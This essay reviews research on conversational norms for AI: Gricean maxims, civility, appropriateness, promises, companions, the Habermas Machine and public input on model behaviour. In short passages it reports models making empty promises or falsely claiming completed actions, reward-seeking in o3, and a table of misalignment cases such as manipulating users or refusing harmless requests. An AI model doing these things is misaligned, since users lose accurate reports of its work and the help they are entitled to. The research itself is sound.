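All these views rule out insults, threats and attempts to wreck public discussion. They also value sincerity, because people in a democracy talk about their needs and identities as well as facts. A chatbot isn't a citizen, so it has no right to free speech and nobody has to tolerate its opinions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel still wanted it to follow democratic norms, because the way machines talk may affect how people treat each other.

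Creative work is meant to be original and needs freedom to break rules. Factual accuracy hardly matters in a story, and a private storytelling session needn't be civil. Expressives and commissives are acceptable as role-play, since a character can be furious or swear revenge. But this freedom has limits. *AI Dungeon*, an adventure game that used a language model to write its plots, sometimes responded to players' prompts with sexual stories about children.

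### One question in three conversations

Suppose a city raised its minimum wage last year, and someone asks an AI system whether the rise cost jobs.

A research assistant might find a study in which employment at the city's restaurants fell by 1% relative to those in a neighbouring city, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3% fall to a 1% rise. The assistant should report that the data fit a moderate loss of jobs or none, rather than answer yes or no, and explain that the comparison assumes the two cities would otherwise have changed in the same way. If the user insists on a verdict, the assistant should explain that the threshold for one is partly a choice about which mistake is worse. Wrongly concluding that jobs were lost could deprive low-paid workers of their next pay rise, while wrongly concluding that none were could lead to some of them losing their jobs.

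Now suppose the system moderates the city's online forum. A café owner writes that the rise forced him to cut two jobs, and a cleaner writes that she can finally pay her rent. The moderator should make clear that these are reports of what happened to two people, not estimates of employment across the city. It should also stop other users from calling the owner a parasite. On the liberal view, the owner may oppose the policy simply because it costs him money, while on the republican view he should explain why it is bad for the city. Under Habermas's ideal, the moderator would also ask who is missing from the discussion, such as the two people who lost their jobs.

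In DeepMind's summary, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggested that a comprehensive presentation of the data may matter less in public deliberation than in science. In a public forum before a city vote, for example, it would be reasonable to leave out a long explanation of confidence intervals. It would not be reasonable to leave a false figure uncorrected, because residents could rely on it when they vote.

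A language model helping a novelist can write a scene in which a café owner sacks his whole staff at midnight on the day a law takes effect, and it shouldn't be expected to give a confidence interval. But if the novelist then asks, "Would that really happen?", the model's answer should meet the standard for scientific conversation.

### Advice to designers

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommended different tests for different utterances, caution about human-like language, and research on the gap between literal and contextual meaning. They wanted a more diverse set of people to label training data, because outsiders to a community often misread what its members imply. They also wanted the public to help decide what the discursive ideals are and how to weigh them against each other, and they hoped researchers could use the framework to evaluate real conversations.

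The paper's most original suggestion was "context construction and elucidation", in which an agent helps people see what kind of conversation they are having. The forum's moderator might point out that the owner and the cleaner agree on the facts but disagree about who should bear the cost. Human mediators do this well. It also gives the agent some power over the argument, because the way it describes the dispute can favor one side.

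Kasirzadeh and Gabriel called their account of the three ideals impressionistic. They relied on an English-speaking tradition in philosophy and linguistics and considered only written English. They wrote that it was an important open question whether other languages and cultures would produce different ideals.

### Who decides what kind of conversation it is

The proposal works best when the designer has chosen the domain in advance, as with a tool built for chemists. With a general-purpose chatbot, either the user has to say what kind of conversation it is or the model has to infer it from the wording. If the model infers wrongly, it can add needless caveats to a joke or treat a medical question as a riddle.

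Letting users decide creates a loophole. Suppose a campaigner asks a chatbot for a short story in which a real, well-known economist announces that the wage rise destroyed 10,000 jobs, then pastes the speech into a leaflet. No norm of truthfulness applied when the chatbot wrote the speech, because it was fiction within the conversation.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warned about malicious content produced under the pretence of creative use, but offered no test for it. One possible test is to ask what effect the text would have outside the conversation. An invented economist in a leaflet would fool few people for long, but a fabricated quotation from a real economist could do damage.

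Satire is harder because it belongs to two domains. A sketch in which the mayor weeps over the price of a flat white is uncivil and untrue, but it may also be a fair contribution to the debate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledged that conversations are likely to mix domains and that satire breaks norms on purpose, but they gave no rule for deciding which norms give way. It seems sensible to permit the violations that the satire needs, such as exaggeration. Satire rarely needs a made-up statistic that readers will take for a real one.

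### Madagascar and the Trobriand Islands

Another doubt is whether Grice's maxims hold outside the societies he knew. In *The universality of conversational postulates* (Keenan, 1976), the linguistic anthropologist Elinor Ochs Keenan compared them with how people in Madagascar talk. She found Grice's analysis useful but argued that it needed careful comparison between cultures. Her best-known claim is that speakers of Malagasy regularly give less information than their listeners need.

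Prince (1982), in *Grice and Universality*, disputed Keenan's reading of her own examples. In one, somebody asks where a person's mother is and is told that she is either in the house or at the market. According to Keenan, the listener doesn't conclude that the speaker lacks more precise information. But Keenan also reported that new information is scarce in these communities and that withholding it brings prestige. Prince replied that the listener must then recognise that the speaker is withholding something, which is possible only if the listener expects a fuller answer. So the maxim of quantity still applies, even though the speaker openly breaks it.

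In the other example, someone asks how to open a door and is told that if one doesn't open it from the inside, it won't open. This doesn't logically imply that the door will open from the inside, since "if not P, then not Q" doesn't imply "if P, then Q". The door might be sealed shut. Prince assumed that the listener still believes the inside is worth trying, and the maxim of quantity explains why.

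Senft (2008), in *The case*, made a similar objection about Kilivila, the language of the Trobriand Islands in Papua New Guinea. Its speakers use the name *biga sopa* for joking, lying or indirect speech that nobody vouches for, and this is their default way of talking. Senft concluded that they don't observe the maxims of quality and manner. But if they have a name for this kind of speech, they presumably expect speakers to vouch for what they say the rest of the time. Senft also complained that the maxims are too vague to test. Prince had already pointed out that these two objections are hard to reconcile, because a theory must be specific enough to test if it can be shown to fail in one language.

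Prince's defence is convincing, but it helps Kasirzadeh and Gabriel less than it helps Grice. Prince defended the maxims as expectations that listeners use to draw inferences, and such expectations can persist however often speakers violate them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel needed the maxims to be standards that a good agent meets. A Malagasy speaker who keeps quiet about her mother's whereabouts isn't conversing badly by local standards, and a chatbot that always volunteers all the information it has might seem crass to Malagasy speakers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cited Keenan in a footnote on whether the maxims are universal, and left the question for later research.

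### Civility and its critics

Critics of civility argue that it favours people who are already comfortable. In his letter from Birmingham jail in 1963, Martin Luther King Jr. criticised white moderates who preferred the absence of tension to justice. In "Against Deliberation" (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that people who call for calm, reasoned discussion tend to discount those who sound emotional or unpolished, who often have the most to complain about. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe, whom Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cited as a critic of Habermas, doubted that discussion can resolve real political conflict.

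Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offered a partial answer, which was that agents should serve the values behind civility rather than local manners. This works well for the agent's own speech, since it is hard to think of a good reason for a city's chatbot to insult a resident. It works less well when the agent moderates other people. One of the café's former workers may write an angry, abusive post about losing her job. If the system deletes it, the forum becomes more civil but loses the testimony that Habermas's ideal was most meant to include. A moderator could do better by keeping the substance and asking her to drop the abuse, though that still makes her edit herself for the comfort of others.

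### Maxims for people and machines

In *Language Models in Dialogue*, Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues at IBM (2024) started from Grice's four maxims and added two more. Benevolence requires a speaker not to be insensitive, rude or harmful, and not to go along with harmful or unethical requests. Transparency requires a speaker to be open about the limits of its knowledge, what it can and can't do, and which subjects it is unwilling to discuss. They applied all six maxims to people as well as machines, though the two may satisfy them in different ways.

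The additions fill gaps in Grice's maxims. The maxims require cooperation but not decency, so a poisoner's accomplice could follow them perfectly. Transparency addresses a habit that training can create, which is answering as if the model were human. When Google's LaMDA answered "I don't know" to a question about its favourite island, human raters often marked it down, although the answer was accurate for a system that has never visited one.

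Miehling and colleagues then tested whether language models could judge conversations by the maxims. They broke the maxims into smaller rules and had three openly available models use twelve of these to label responses in 1,000 conversations. People labelled 50 of the conversations for comparison. One rule tended to affect the models' judgment of another. In one conversation, a user asked which wires to cut to disrupt a car's engine, and the assistant explained how. The explanation was on topic, but Llama 3 70B labelled it off-topic on the grounds that the request might be harmful.

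The test used only fifty hand-labelled conversations, and it measured how models interpret the maxims, not how well they follow them. Miehling and colleagues also acknowledged that their view of good conversation was Western. But the result matters to anyone who uses language models as judges, because separate scores for relevance, clarity and harm may all reflect harm.

### Appropriateness in place of ideals

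Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), a group mostly at Google DeepMind that included William Isaac, developed a rival account in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They agreed with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that good speech depends on context, but worked out its norms from what people approve and disapprove of, not from the purpose of a conversation as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had.

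They define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent, and a sanction as any expression of social approval or disapproval, from a smile to a prison sentence. A behaviour is normative when a widely shared convention of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. Norms can be explicit, such as laws, or implicit, such as how close to stand to someone. People follow implicit norms without being able to state them. On this account norms can be largely arbitrary, so an AI system can't deduce them from the aims of a conversation and has to learn them from a community's reactions.

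The theory suggests that users could decide the domain by choosing an app. If the comedy assistant and the technical support assistant have separate icons on a phone, the user accepts one set of norms by choosing an icon, and someone who opens the comedy app has little right to complain about jokes. This solution is neat, but it only helps people who open a specialised app, not the novelist who wants to know, halfway through a story, whether the sacking was realistic.

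Leibo and colleagues also pointed out that a chatbot usually has little information about its situation, such as who is asking, why, and whether anyone else is watching, so bland language is its safest choice. They proposed giving it more information, such as the user's region, the day's news and the purpose of the app. Age, gender and race would help too. For example, automatic filters often rate drag queens' posts as toxic because of words that members of that community use playfully with each other. But a system that records such facts can learn to discriminate by them, and many people would rather keep them private. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel didn't discuss these drawbacks.

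This standard could leave a stable but unjust society as it is, as could their later proposal to do without moral convergence. Leibo and colleagues acknowledged the problem, noting that people once considered slavery appropriate. They also cited research showing that women more often end up with thankless tasks at work, partly because everyone expects them to accept. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel can criticise a custom of deference for failing to express respect, whereas someone relying only on a theory of appropriateness can only note that the custom exists or predict that it will cause conflict.

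Leibo and colleagues were also too quick to dismiss older worries about alignment. Like Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, they relied on language models' grasp of what people mean, and they expected failures to look more like an actor forgetting which part to play. Researchers later found reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3, which doesn't match that expectation.

### Promises that a machine can keep

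The advice against commissives, such as promises, assumed that agents had no lasting memory and no way to act. Many agents now have lasting memory and can act. For example, an assistant with a scheduling tool can promise a reminder for tomorrow and deliver it.

The original test of a promise, whether the speaker keeps it, is also little help to someone deciding tonight whether to set an alarm as well. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) offered a test that can be applied as soon as the promise is made. A promise is empty if nothing in the agent's tools or set-up could carry it out. For example, the agent may promise to send an email without an email tool, promise to act at a time when it won't be running, or promise that a colleague will call when it has no way to ask one. If the agent has the right tool but doesn't use it in the same turn, the promise is also empty.

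Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests, such as reminding the user to pay the rent. In the basic set-up, the models had no tools and no information about whether they would run again. Four fairly small open models failed in 45.9% of responses, either by making empty promises or by claiming to have done something they hadn't. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, mostly because it declined or asked questions instead. Even with the right tool, every model sometimes made the promise and didn't use the tool.

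GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the responses, including its own, so its low figure deserves some caution. The requests also aren't a sample of what people usually ask. Tang and colleagues searched two large public collections of chatbot conversations, but no request from those collections passed their review, and they wrote more than half of the final set from templates. The study therefore shows what models do when someone asks for a promise, but not how often that happens.

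Telling the open models what they could and couldn't do nearly halved their failures in the set-up without tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. A stricter instruction, to use the tool or refuse, removed most failures but also made the models refuse more things they could have done. A general rule against promises has the same problem. Users would have lost very little under such a rule in 2022, but now they would lose their reminders.

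### Feelings and companions

The advice against expressives conflicts with the appeal of AI companions, which many people now use and which depend on seeming to have feelings. Whether language models have feelings to express remains unsettled. Leibo and colleagues distinguished companions from tools. A tool can treat its user as a shopkeeper treats a customer, while a companion has to behave like a friend or partner, remember birthdays and build up a shared history. They concentrated on tools and did not address the practical side of companions.

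An AI companion that never used expressives would hardly be a companion. The exception for role-play could perhaps cover it, but unlike a novelist writing a scene, someone who says goodnight to the same character for a year may not know when the role-play is over. *LCAM* (2026), a framework for diagnosing failures in conversation with AI, treats a system's emotional stance as a separate layer of alignment and warns of ethical risks when people treat such systems as social agents to a greater degree than the systems can warrant.

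The exception for therapy fits companions better. It permits expressives that improve someone's well-being, provided the person understands what they are talking to. Companies could apply both conditions, but improvement in well-being is hard to check. A user might feel better after every conversation and still see less of their friends each month, and a rating at the end of each chat would record only the better mood.

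Leibo and colleagues saw a further danger in companions that agree with everything. A user may send one a racist joke just to see what happens. If the companion plays along, the user may come to think such jokes are normal and start to mean them. Leibo and colleagues suggested that, where a human friend might wince, a companion should sometimes point out that the joke could hurt people. That reply can be an assertive, though a friend would more naturally say, "I don't like that."

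## Language models that write consensus statements for divided groups (2022 to 2024)

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to read several people's opinions on a political question and write a single statement meant to win as much approval as possible across the group. This is harder than pleasing one user, because the model can't agree with everyone when they disagree with each other.

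Developers had usually trained language models to suit a "generic" user. Bakker and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, focused instead on the differences in what people want. In 2020, Gabriel had been sceptical of formulas that add up preferences. Bakker's group used such a formula in its system, but also asked people what they thought of the result.

### From opinions to a group statement

The system works in four steps:

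1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to renationalise the railways.
2. A language model with 70 billion parameters reads the opinions and drafts several candidate statements.
3. A reward model predicts how strongly each member would agree with each candidate, judging by what that member wrote.
4. A social welfare function, a rule that turns individual scores into one score for the group, ranks the candidates.

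The researchers had participants rate earlier drafts for agreement and quality. They then trained the language model further on the highly rated drafts and trained the reward model on the ratings. The reward model makes a separate prediction for each person, unlike an ordinary reward model.

Suppose the predicted scores for a statement are r₁ to rₙ, all above zero. The group's score is then

W = ((r₁^(1−α) + r₂^(1−α) + … + rₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α)).

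The parameter α sets how heavily the rule penalises inequality between members. At α = 0, W is the ordinary mean. As α approaches 1, W becomes the nth root of the product of the scores, so the rule ranks statements by that product. As α grows without limit, only the lowest score counts, as in Rawls's maximin rule.

The choice can change which statement wins. Suppose Maya, Oskar and Leon are discussing their town's buses, and Leon drives a van for a living. The reward model predicts how each would rate three statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

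| Statement | Maya | Oskar | Leon | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses should be free for everyone, paid for by a charge on drivers | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 49 |
| Buses should be free for people on low incomes, paid for out of parking fees | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4.67 | 3 | 90 |
| Good buses matter to the town, and fares should be fair | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |

The mean score is highest for free buses for everyone, although Leon strongly disagrees. The product of the scores is highest for free buses for people on low incomes, because one very low score greatly reduces the product. Any α from 0.5 to 3 gives the same result. The minimum score is highest for the statement about fair fares, which has almost no content and which nobody dislikes.

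In the experiments, though, the choice of welfare function made no clear difference. This may be because one model wrote all the candidate statements from the same opinions, so a statement that nobody minded often had the highest mean rating too.

### What the first system achieved

People preferred the best model's statements more than 70% of the time to those of language models given instructions but not the extra training. They also preferred them more than 65% of the time to the best human-written opinions. The ranking step helped, since the full system did significantly better than a similarly trained model without it.

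The comparison with human opinions was an easier test than it sounds, because those people were stating their own views and nobody had asked them to speak for the group. A fairer comparison would use statements by people trying to write something everyone could accept.

Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the statements depended on what particular people had said. They secretly left some members' opinions out of the input, and those members rated their agreement with the resulting statements 0.47 points lower. So the model was drawing on the opinions it received, not just producing pleasant text that anyone would accept. But the difference is modest, and an organiser who left out someone's opinion might well go undetected.

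### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described a successor, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, whose ideal of free and equal discussion Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had also drawn on. It replaces the welfare function with an election and lets people criticise the result.

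A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The language model, a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, drafts 16 candidate consensus statements, and a much smaller reward model predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings to choose one statement, and repeats the process to produce several.

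The members then rank these statements themselves and privately critique the winner. The model uses the critiques to draft revised statements, which the members also rank. Finally, they choose between the winners of the two rankings. The procedure combines the two routes that Gabriel distinguished, because a formula adds up predicted preferences and then people vote.

Both the predicted and the real election use the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. If majorities prefer one statement to each of the others, it wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of majority wins and rates each chain by its narrowest win. Near-copies of a statement can't split its vote, which is useful when one model writes all the candidates. Like every ranked voting method for three or more options, the Schulze method can't meet all the fairness conditions in Arrow's theorem.

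*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), which Gabriel co-wrote, gives the reasons for abandoning scores. Adding them up assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, and it may reward people who exaggerate. Suppose Leon praises free buses for people on low incomes so warmly that the reward model predicts he would give that statement a 7 instead of a 3. The statement then wins because its mean score rises to 6. With rankings, his enthusiasm would not help him, because Maya and Oskar still prefer free buses for everyone.

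But rankings also don't record that Leon hates that proposal. It wins two votes to one, and he has to hope his critique will change it.

Tessler and colleagues found some evidence that critiques help people in the minority. They used a model that represents text as numbers to place opinions and statements on a line from disagreement to agreement. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in those revised after critiques. The measure is rough, since people's positions on the line correlated only moderately (r = 0.64) with the positions they reported.

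People nevertheless moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

### Human mediators and changes of mind

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator. Mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever their group preferred their statement to the machine's. Neither the mediators nor the machine had access to any critiques.

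Groups preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. Those statements were longer, at 126 words on average against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside readers rated them clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

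This is a small lead over amateurs, and it doesn't show how the machine would compare with a professional mediator. Tessler and colleagues thought the machine's speed and its potential for larger groups mattered more than this lead. It writes a statement in seconds, while people took several minutes.

The evidence for the critique stage is better. In 64% to 68% of final choices, people preferred the revised statement. They might have preferred it because it came later and they had put some effort into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine received only some of them. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that took account of critiques.

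People's own positions also converged. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the percentage on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, so a split of three to two scores 20 and a split of four to one scores 60. The average rose by about eight points, roughly the effect of one person in every five groups changing sides. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

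For comparison, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't rise. But they couldn't ask each other questions or answer objections, so the study doesn't compare the machine with a discussion. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged similarly in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the effect may come from having any mediator.

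### The virtual citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot to discuss public policy. Tessler and colleagues held one online with 200 people representative of the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Participants met for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them.

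| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the prison and asylum questions and more marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change at all.

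Tessler and colleagues tested whether the language model had pushed people towards its own politics by checking whether groups that saw more statements leaning towards a position moved further towards it. They found no significant relationship, but the estimate pointed in that direction (p = 0.15), so a modest influence remains possible. Unlike real assemblies, this one also didn't hear from experts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which proposes a way to assess how democratic AI systems are, observes that the machine doesn't inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed.

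### Agreeing on a text and agreeing on principles

Five people can endorse a paragraph about prisons without agreeing on what punishment is for. Tessler and colleagues accepted this, and thought some people might endorse a statement because it described a disagreement fairly, even if it didn't match their own view. In the later paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. On this account, a statement that describes the group as agreeing on one point and disagreeing on another can succeed.

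That is a sensible aim for a meeting, but principles for AI have to apply to cases that nobody discussed. Suppose a group endorses the statement "An assistant should respect adults' choices and protect them from serious harm." A user then asks the assistant to plan a ten-day fast. Half the group expects a plan with warnings, the other half expects a refusal, and both can quote the statement in support. The 84 documents on AI ethics had the same weakness, since they used the same words for different demands.

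Researchers could test for this by asking people to judge a set of specific requests before and after they agree on a statement. If their judgments don't converge, they have agreed on little more than the wording. None of the assembly's nine questions concerned how AI should behave.

The public can agree on the details of an algorithm, given enough time. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and others helped rewrite the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, a process that took 20 years. People had objected that the old algorithm might discriminate against the elderly and neglect medical urgency. The participants argued over the actual rule and its trade-offs. The new algorithm weighs ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it.

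### Bland statements and large groups

Rewarding a model for approval can encourage it to leave out anything that might lose approval. The outside readers' ratings suggest that this wasn't a serious problem in groups of five. But Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that larger groups might get "short, bland statements that say little of substance". People also can't easily check a summary of 1,000 opinions for ones the model may have invented.

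As a remedy, they propose working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then search for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, which is an advantage.

The seating plan could affect the result, though. Suppose 100 of the residents use wheelchairs and want step-free bus stops. If one sat at each table, the first-stage statements might all omit this demand. If they filled ten tables, it would appear in ten statements and have a much better chance of reaching the last stage.

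*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes methods that account for the least satisfied person while a language model writes a statement token by token. The paper tests them on discussions from the Habermas Machine's published data, and its main measure uses the same language model in place of human raters. Researchers prompt the model to express each person's opinion and calculate how surprising the consensus statement is under that prompt. The statement's score is the highest of these values, so lower is better.

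This is much cheaper than recruiting people, but a platitude may be unsurprising no matter who says it. A good score could therefore mean that the statement is a fair compromise or that it has little content, and people would have to read it to tell which.

*Habermolt* (2026) describes two alternatives to writing a single statement. Pol.is, an online platform, has people vote on each other's short statements and groups them by how they voted, so everyone can see where they disagree. Generative social choice selects a set of statements that represents people's opinions in proportion to how many hold them. Leon could then have a statement of his own. But a town can run only one bus policy, and a developer who wanted a single rule for an assistant would still have to choose one.

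### Private opinions in place of argument

Democratic theorists have objected more to how people arrive at the machine's statements than to the statements themselves. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, points out that each person takes part only four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate, and always alone, so nobody has to defend a view to someone who rejects it. The machine takes people's existing preferences as its input, but deliberation should also help people work out what to want.

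Palomo Hernández adds that the designers misread Habermas, whom they cite for the idea that rational people will reach agreement under ideal conditions. In his recent work, however, Habermas calls consensus "unattainable" and asks only that people enter a discussion open to reaching it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a related objection from the philosopher Alessandro Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with each other.

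Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* criticises the evidence because the designers built the machine to move people towards agreement and then counted agreement as success. This criticism is largely fair. Five badly informed people can converge on a mistake, so convergence doesn't show that anyone's view improved.

Some of Palomo Hernández's other criticisms go too far. He describes the machine's approach to fairness as utilitarian, which fits the 2022 system's use of the mean but not the rankings that replaced it. He also argues that the design excludes the possibility that people will find their positions irreconcilable. But a group could endorse a statement to that effect, even though the design does not particularly favor such statements.

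Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede that private mediation may sacrifice trust, empathy and reciprocity. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. Tessler, Evans and colleagues reply that privacy lets people be honest without worrying about what others will think. In surveys, most participants felt they had affected the result, and almost none reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Small meetings also disadvantage people who are affected by the decision but not included in the meeting.

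Two experiments from 2026 provide evidence on whether people need to argue face to face to produce a good policy and to accept it afterwards, though neither used the Habermas Machine.

Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had people use AI before a discussion but not during it. Revel randomly assigned 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups to reflect on the issue with a chatbot, to reflect alone, or not to reflect at all. The chatbot helped people organise their thoughts without steering them towards a view. Groups that used it scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of discussion quality than groups that hadn't reflected, and 0.27 higher than groups that had reflected alone. The benefit was largest where people disagreed. These effects are fairly small, but they show that AI can improve a discussion without replacing it.

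*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) gives a reason to be careful about having a machine speak for people. Its groups contained senior and junior members. When an AI system raised counterarguments of its own, the juniors were more satisfied and less marginalised. In another version, the system also paraphrased the juniors' private messages and posted them for the whole group. The juniors wrote more, but they felt less safe, less influential and less satisfied. Seniors often discounted messages from the AI, and the juniors felt the paraphrased arguments were no longer their own.

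The Habermas Machine also rewrites what people say, but it does so for everyone, and its groups had no bosses. That may be why its participants still felt they had influence. A company that used it to settle a dispute between managers and staff might get a different result.

*Habermolt* proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people, a further step away from direct discussion. It argues that AI has made mediation easier to provide, but that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Representatives would make it easier for busy people to take part, but those people might never hear the argument that would have changed their minds.

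### Who chooses the questions and counts the votes

The researchers wrote 175 sample questions and had a language model generate 10,000 more. They kept about 5,500 after removing some, including those likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández objects that members of a democracy should control their own agenda. One sample question asked whether it would be good to "further increase" corporate taxes, which may suggest that taxes have already gone up a lot. He also notes that the samples covered horoscopes but not the regulation of large technology companies, and that Google owns the researchers' laboratory.

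He acknowledges that generating questions isn't really part of the machine, and that a group could bring its own questions. The objection therefore applies more to the experiments than to the technology. But whoever runs the system would still control parts of it that participants can't easily inspect.

The reward model is the most important of these parts, because its predictions decide which statements people see. Tessler, Evans and colleagues compare an inaccurate prediction to a confusing ballot paper. If the model often misunderstands people who write in non-standard English, their predicted votes will go to the wrong statements, even though all votes count equally. One suggested safeguard is to let people see and correct the predictions.

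A larger model won't necessarily solve this. In the 2024 tests, the small reward model trained on people's rankings did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was given only instructions.

People can also mislead the machine deliberately. It treats the opinions they write as sincere, and someone who used it often might learn which false opinion produces the most favourable statement. Participants in an experiment have little reason to try this, but a lobby group with money at stake would have a reason. Tessler, Evans and colleagues call for more research on insincere opinions and for attempts to break the system before anyone relies on it.

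### Public input on how models behave

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public directly about AI. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), they had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, turned the results into a constitution, and trained a model on it.

This project comes closer to Gabriel's problem than the Habermas Machine does, because it produced a set of principles that a model then learned. Participants could also add their own rules, which gave them some control over the agenda. But the four people who led the project also converted the public's statements into principles, which involved choosing how to word them and which statements to merge.

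*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the resulting model performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and says this points the way to more democratic alignment. The result shows that public input needn't make a model worse, but not that the model follows the public's principles in hard cases or that the public would approve of how it interprets them. The article also notes that the principles apply even when a user disagrees with some or all of them.

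For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. It found that people largely agreed with the document, and it made some changes where they didn't. OpenAI has since said that it is investing in this kind of public feedback to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

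A survey like this can reveal rules that many people dislike, but it gives those people no power to change the rules. OpenAI chose what to ask and which disagreements to act on.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. Its independence would answer the objection about who picks the questions, but would also leave the assembly with no obvious way to make a laboratory follow its decisions.

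## The 2024 report on AI assistants and the theory's later restatements

The people who build an AI assistant decide how much weight to give its user, its maker and everyone else, and will do so until an assembly can make decisions that bind laboratories. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) sets out how they should decide. Its 57 contributors included Kenton, Weidinger and Isaac, who had worked on separate parts of the earlier research. When Gabriel and Manzini (2024) announced the report on DeepMind's website, they asked readers to imagine millions of assistants dealing with one another on people's behalf.

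### What counts as an assistant

Gabriel and colleagues define an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and execute sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. Kenton and colleagues contrasted language agents with delegate agents in 2021, but an assistant under this definition is both, since it talks with people and acts for them.

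The word "function" refers to what the designers intend the system to do. Under the report's definition, an assistant that emails a contract to the wrong client has malfunctioned but is still an assistant. If the definition covered only systems that meet expectations, this one would stop being an assistant whenever it failed. The definition also includes no moral test, so that people who disagree about what assistants ought to do can use the same term.

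Gabriel and colleagues call the system an agent, meaning that it perceives and acts on its surroundings with some autonomy in pursuit of a goal. They don't claim that it has beliefs or desires. The system may choose how to pursue the user's goals but shouldn't set its own.

To act in line with a user's expectations, an assistant must do more than follow instructions. It should avoid plans that the user would find surprising, or check before carrying them out. In a *Nature* comment, *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give the example of a lawyer who tells an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback. The assistant sends it outside the in-house team and breaches confidentiality. Checking with the lawyer first would have prevented this, but an assistant that checks everything doesn't save time.

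User expectations can't be the whole standard, though, because someone who expects a sales pitch from every free app won't be surprised to get one from an assistant. Gabriel and colleagues therefore treat these expectations as only one of the criteria for alignment.

### Four parties and eight failures

Gabriel and colleagues propose treating alignment as a four-way, or "tetradic", relationship between the assistant, the user, the developer and society, whereas discussions of alignment usually involved one agent and either one person or a group. An assistant is misaligned if, in any of six ways, it disproportionately favours one of the four at another's expense, or if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone.

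| Who is wrongly favoured | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | It nudges someone towards wanting things that are easier for it to supply |
| Assistant | Society | It manipulates users in a way that spreads misinformation |
| User | Society | It helps a fraudster imitate a bank's staff |
| Developer | User | It keeps a lonely person talking so that the company can collect more data |
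| Developer | Society | The company profits from an early release while others bear the risk |
| Society | User | It refuses harmless requests in the name of national security |
| Nobody | User | A fault deletes someone's files |
| Nobody | Society | It screens job applicants unfairly, and employers lose good staff too |

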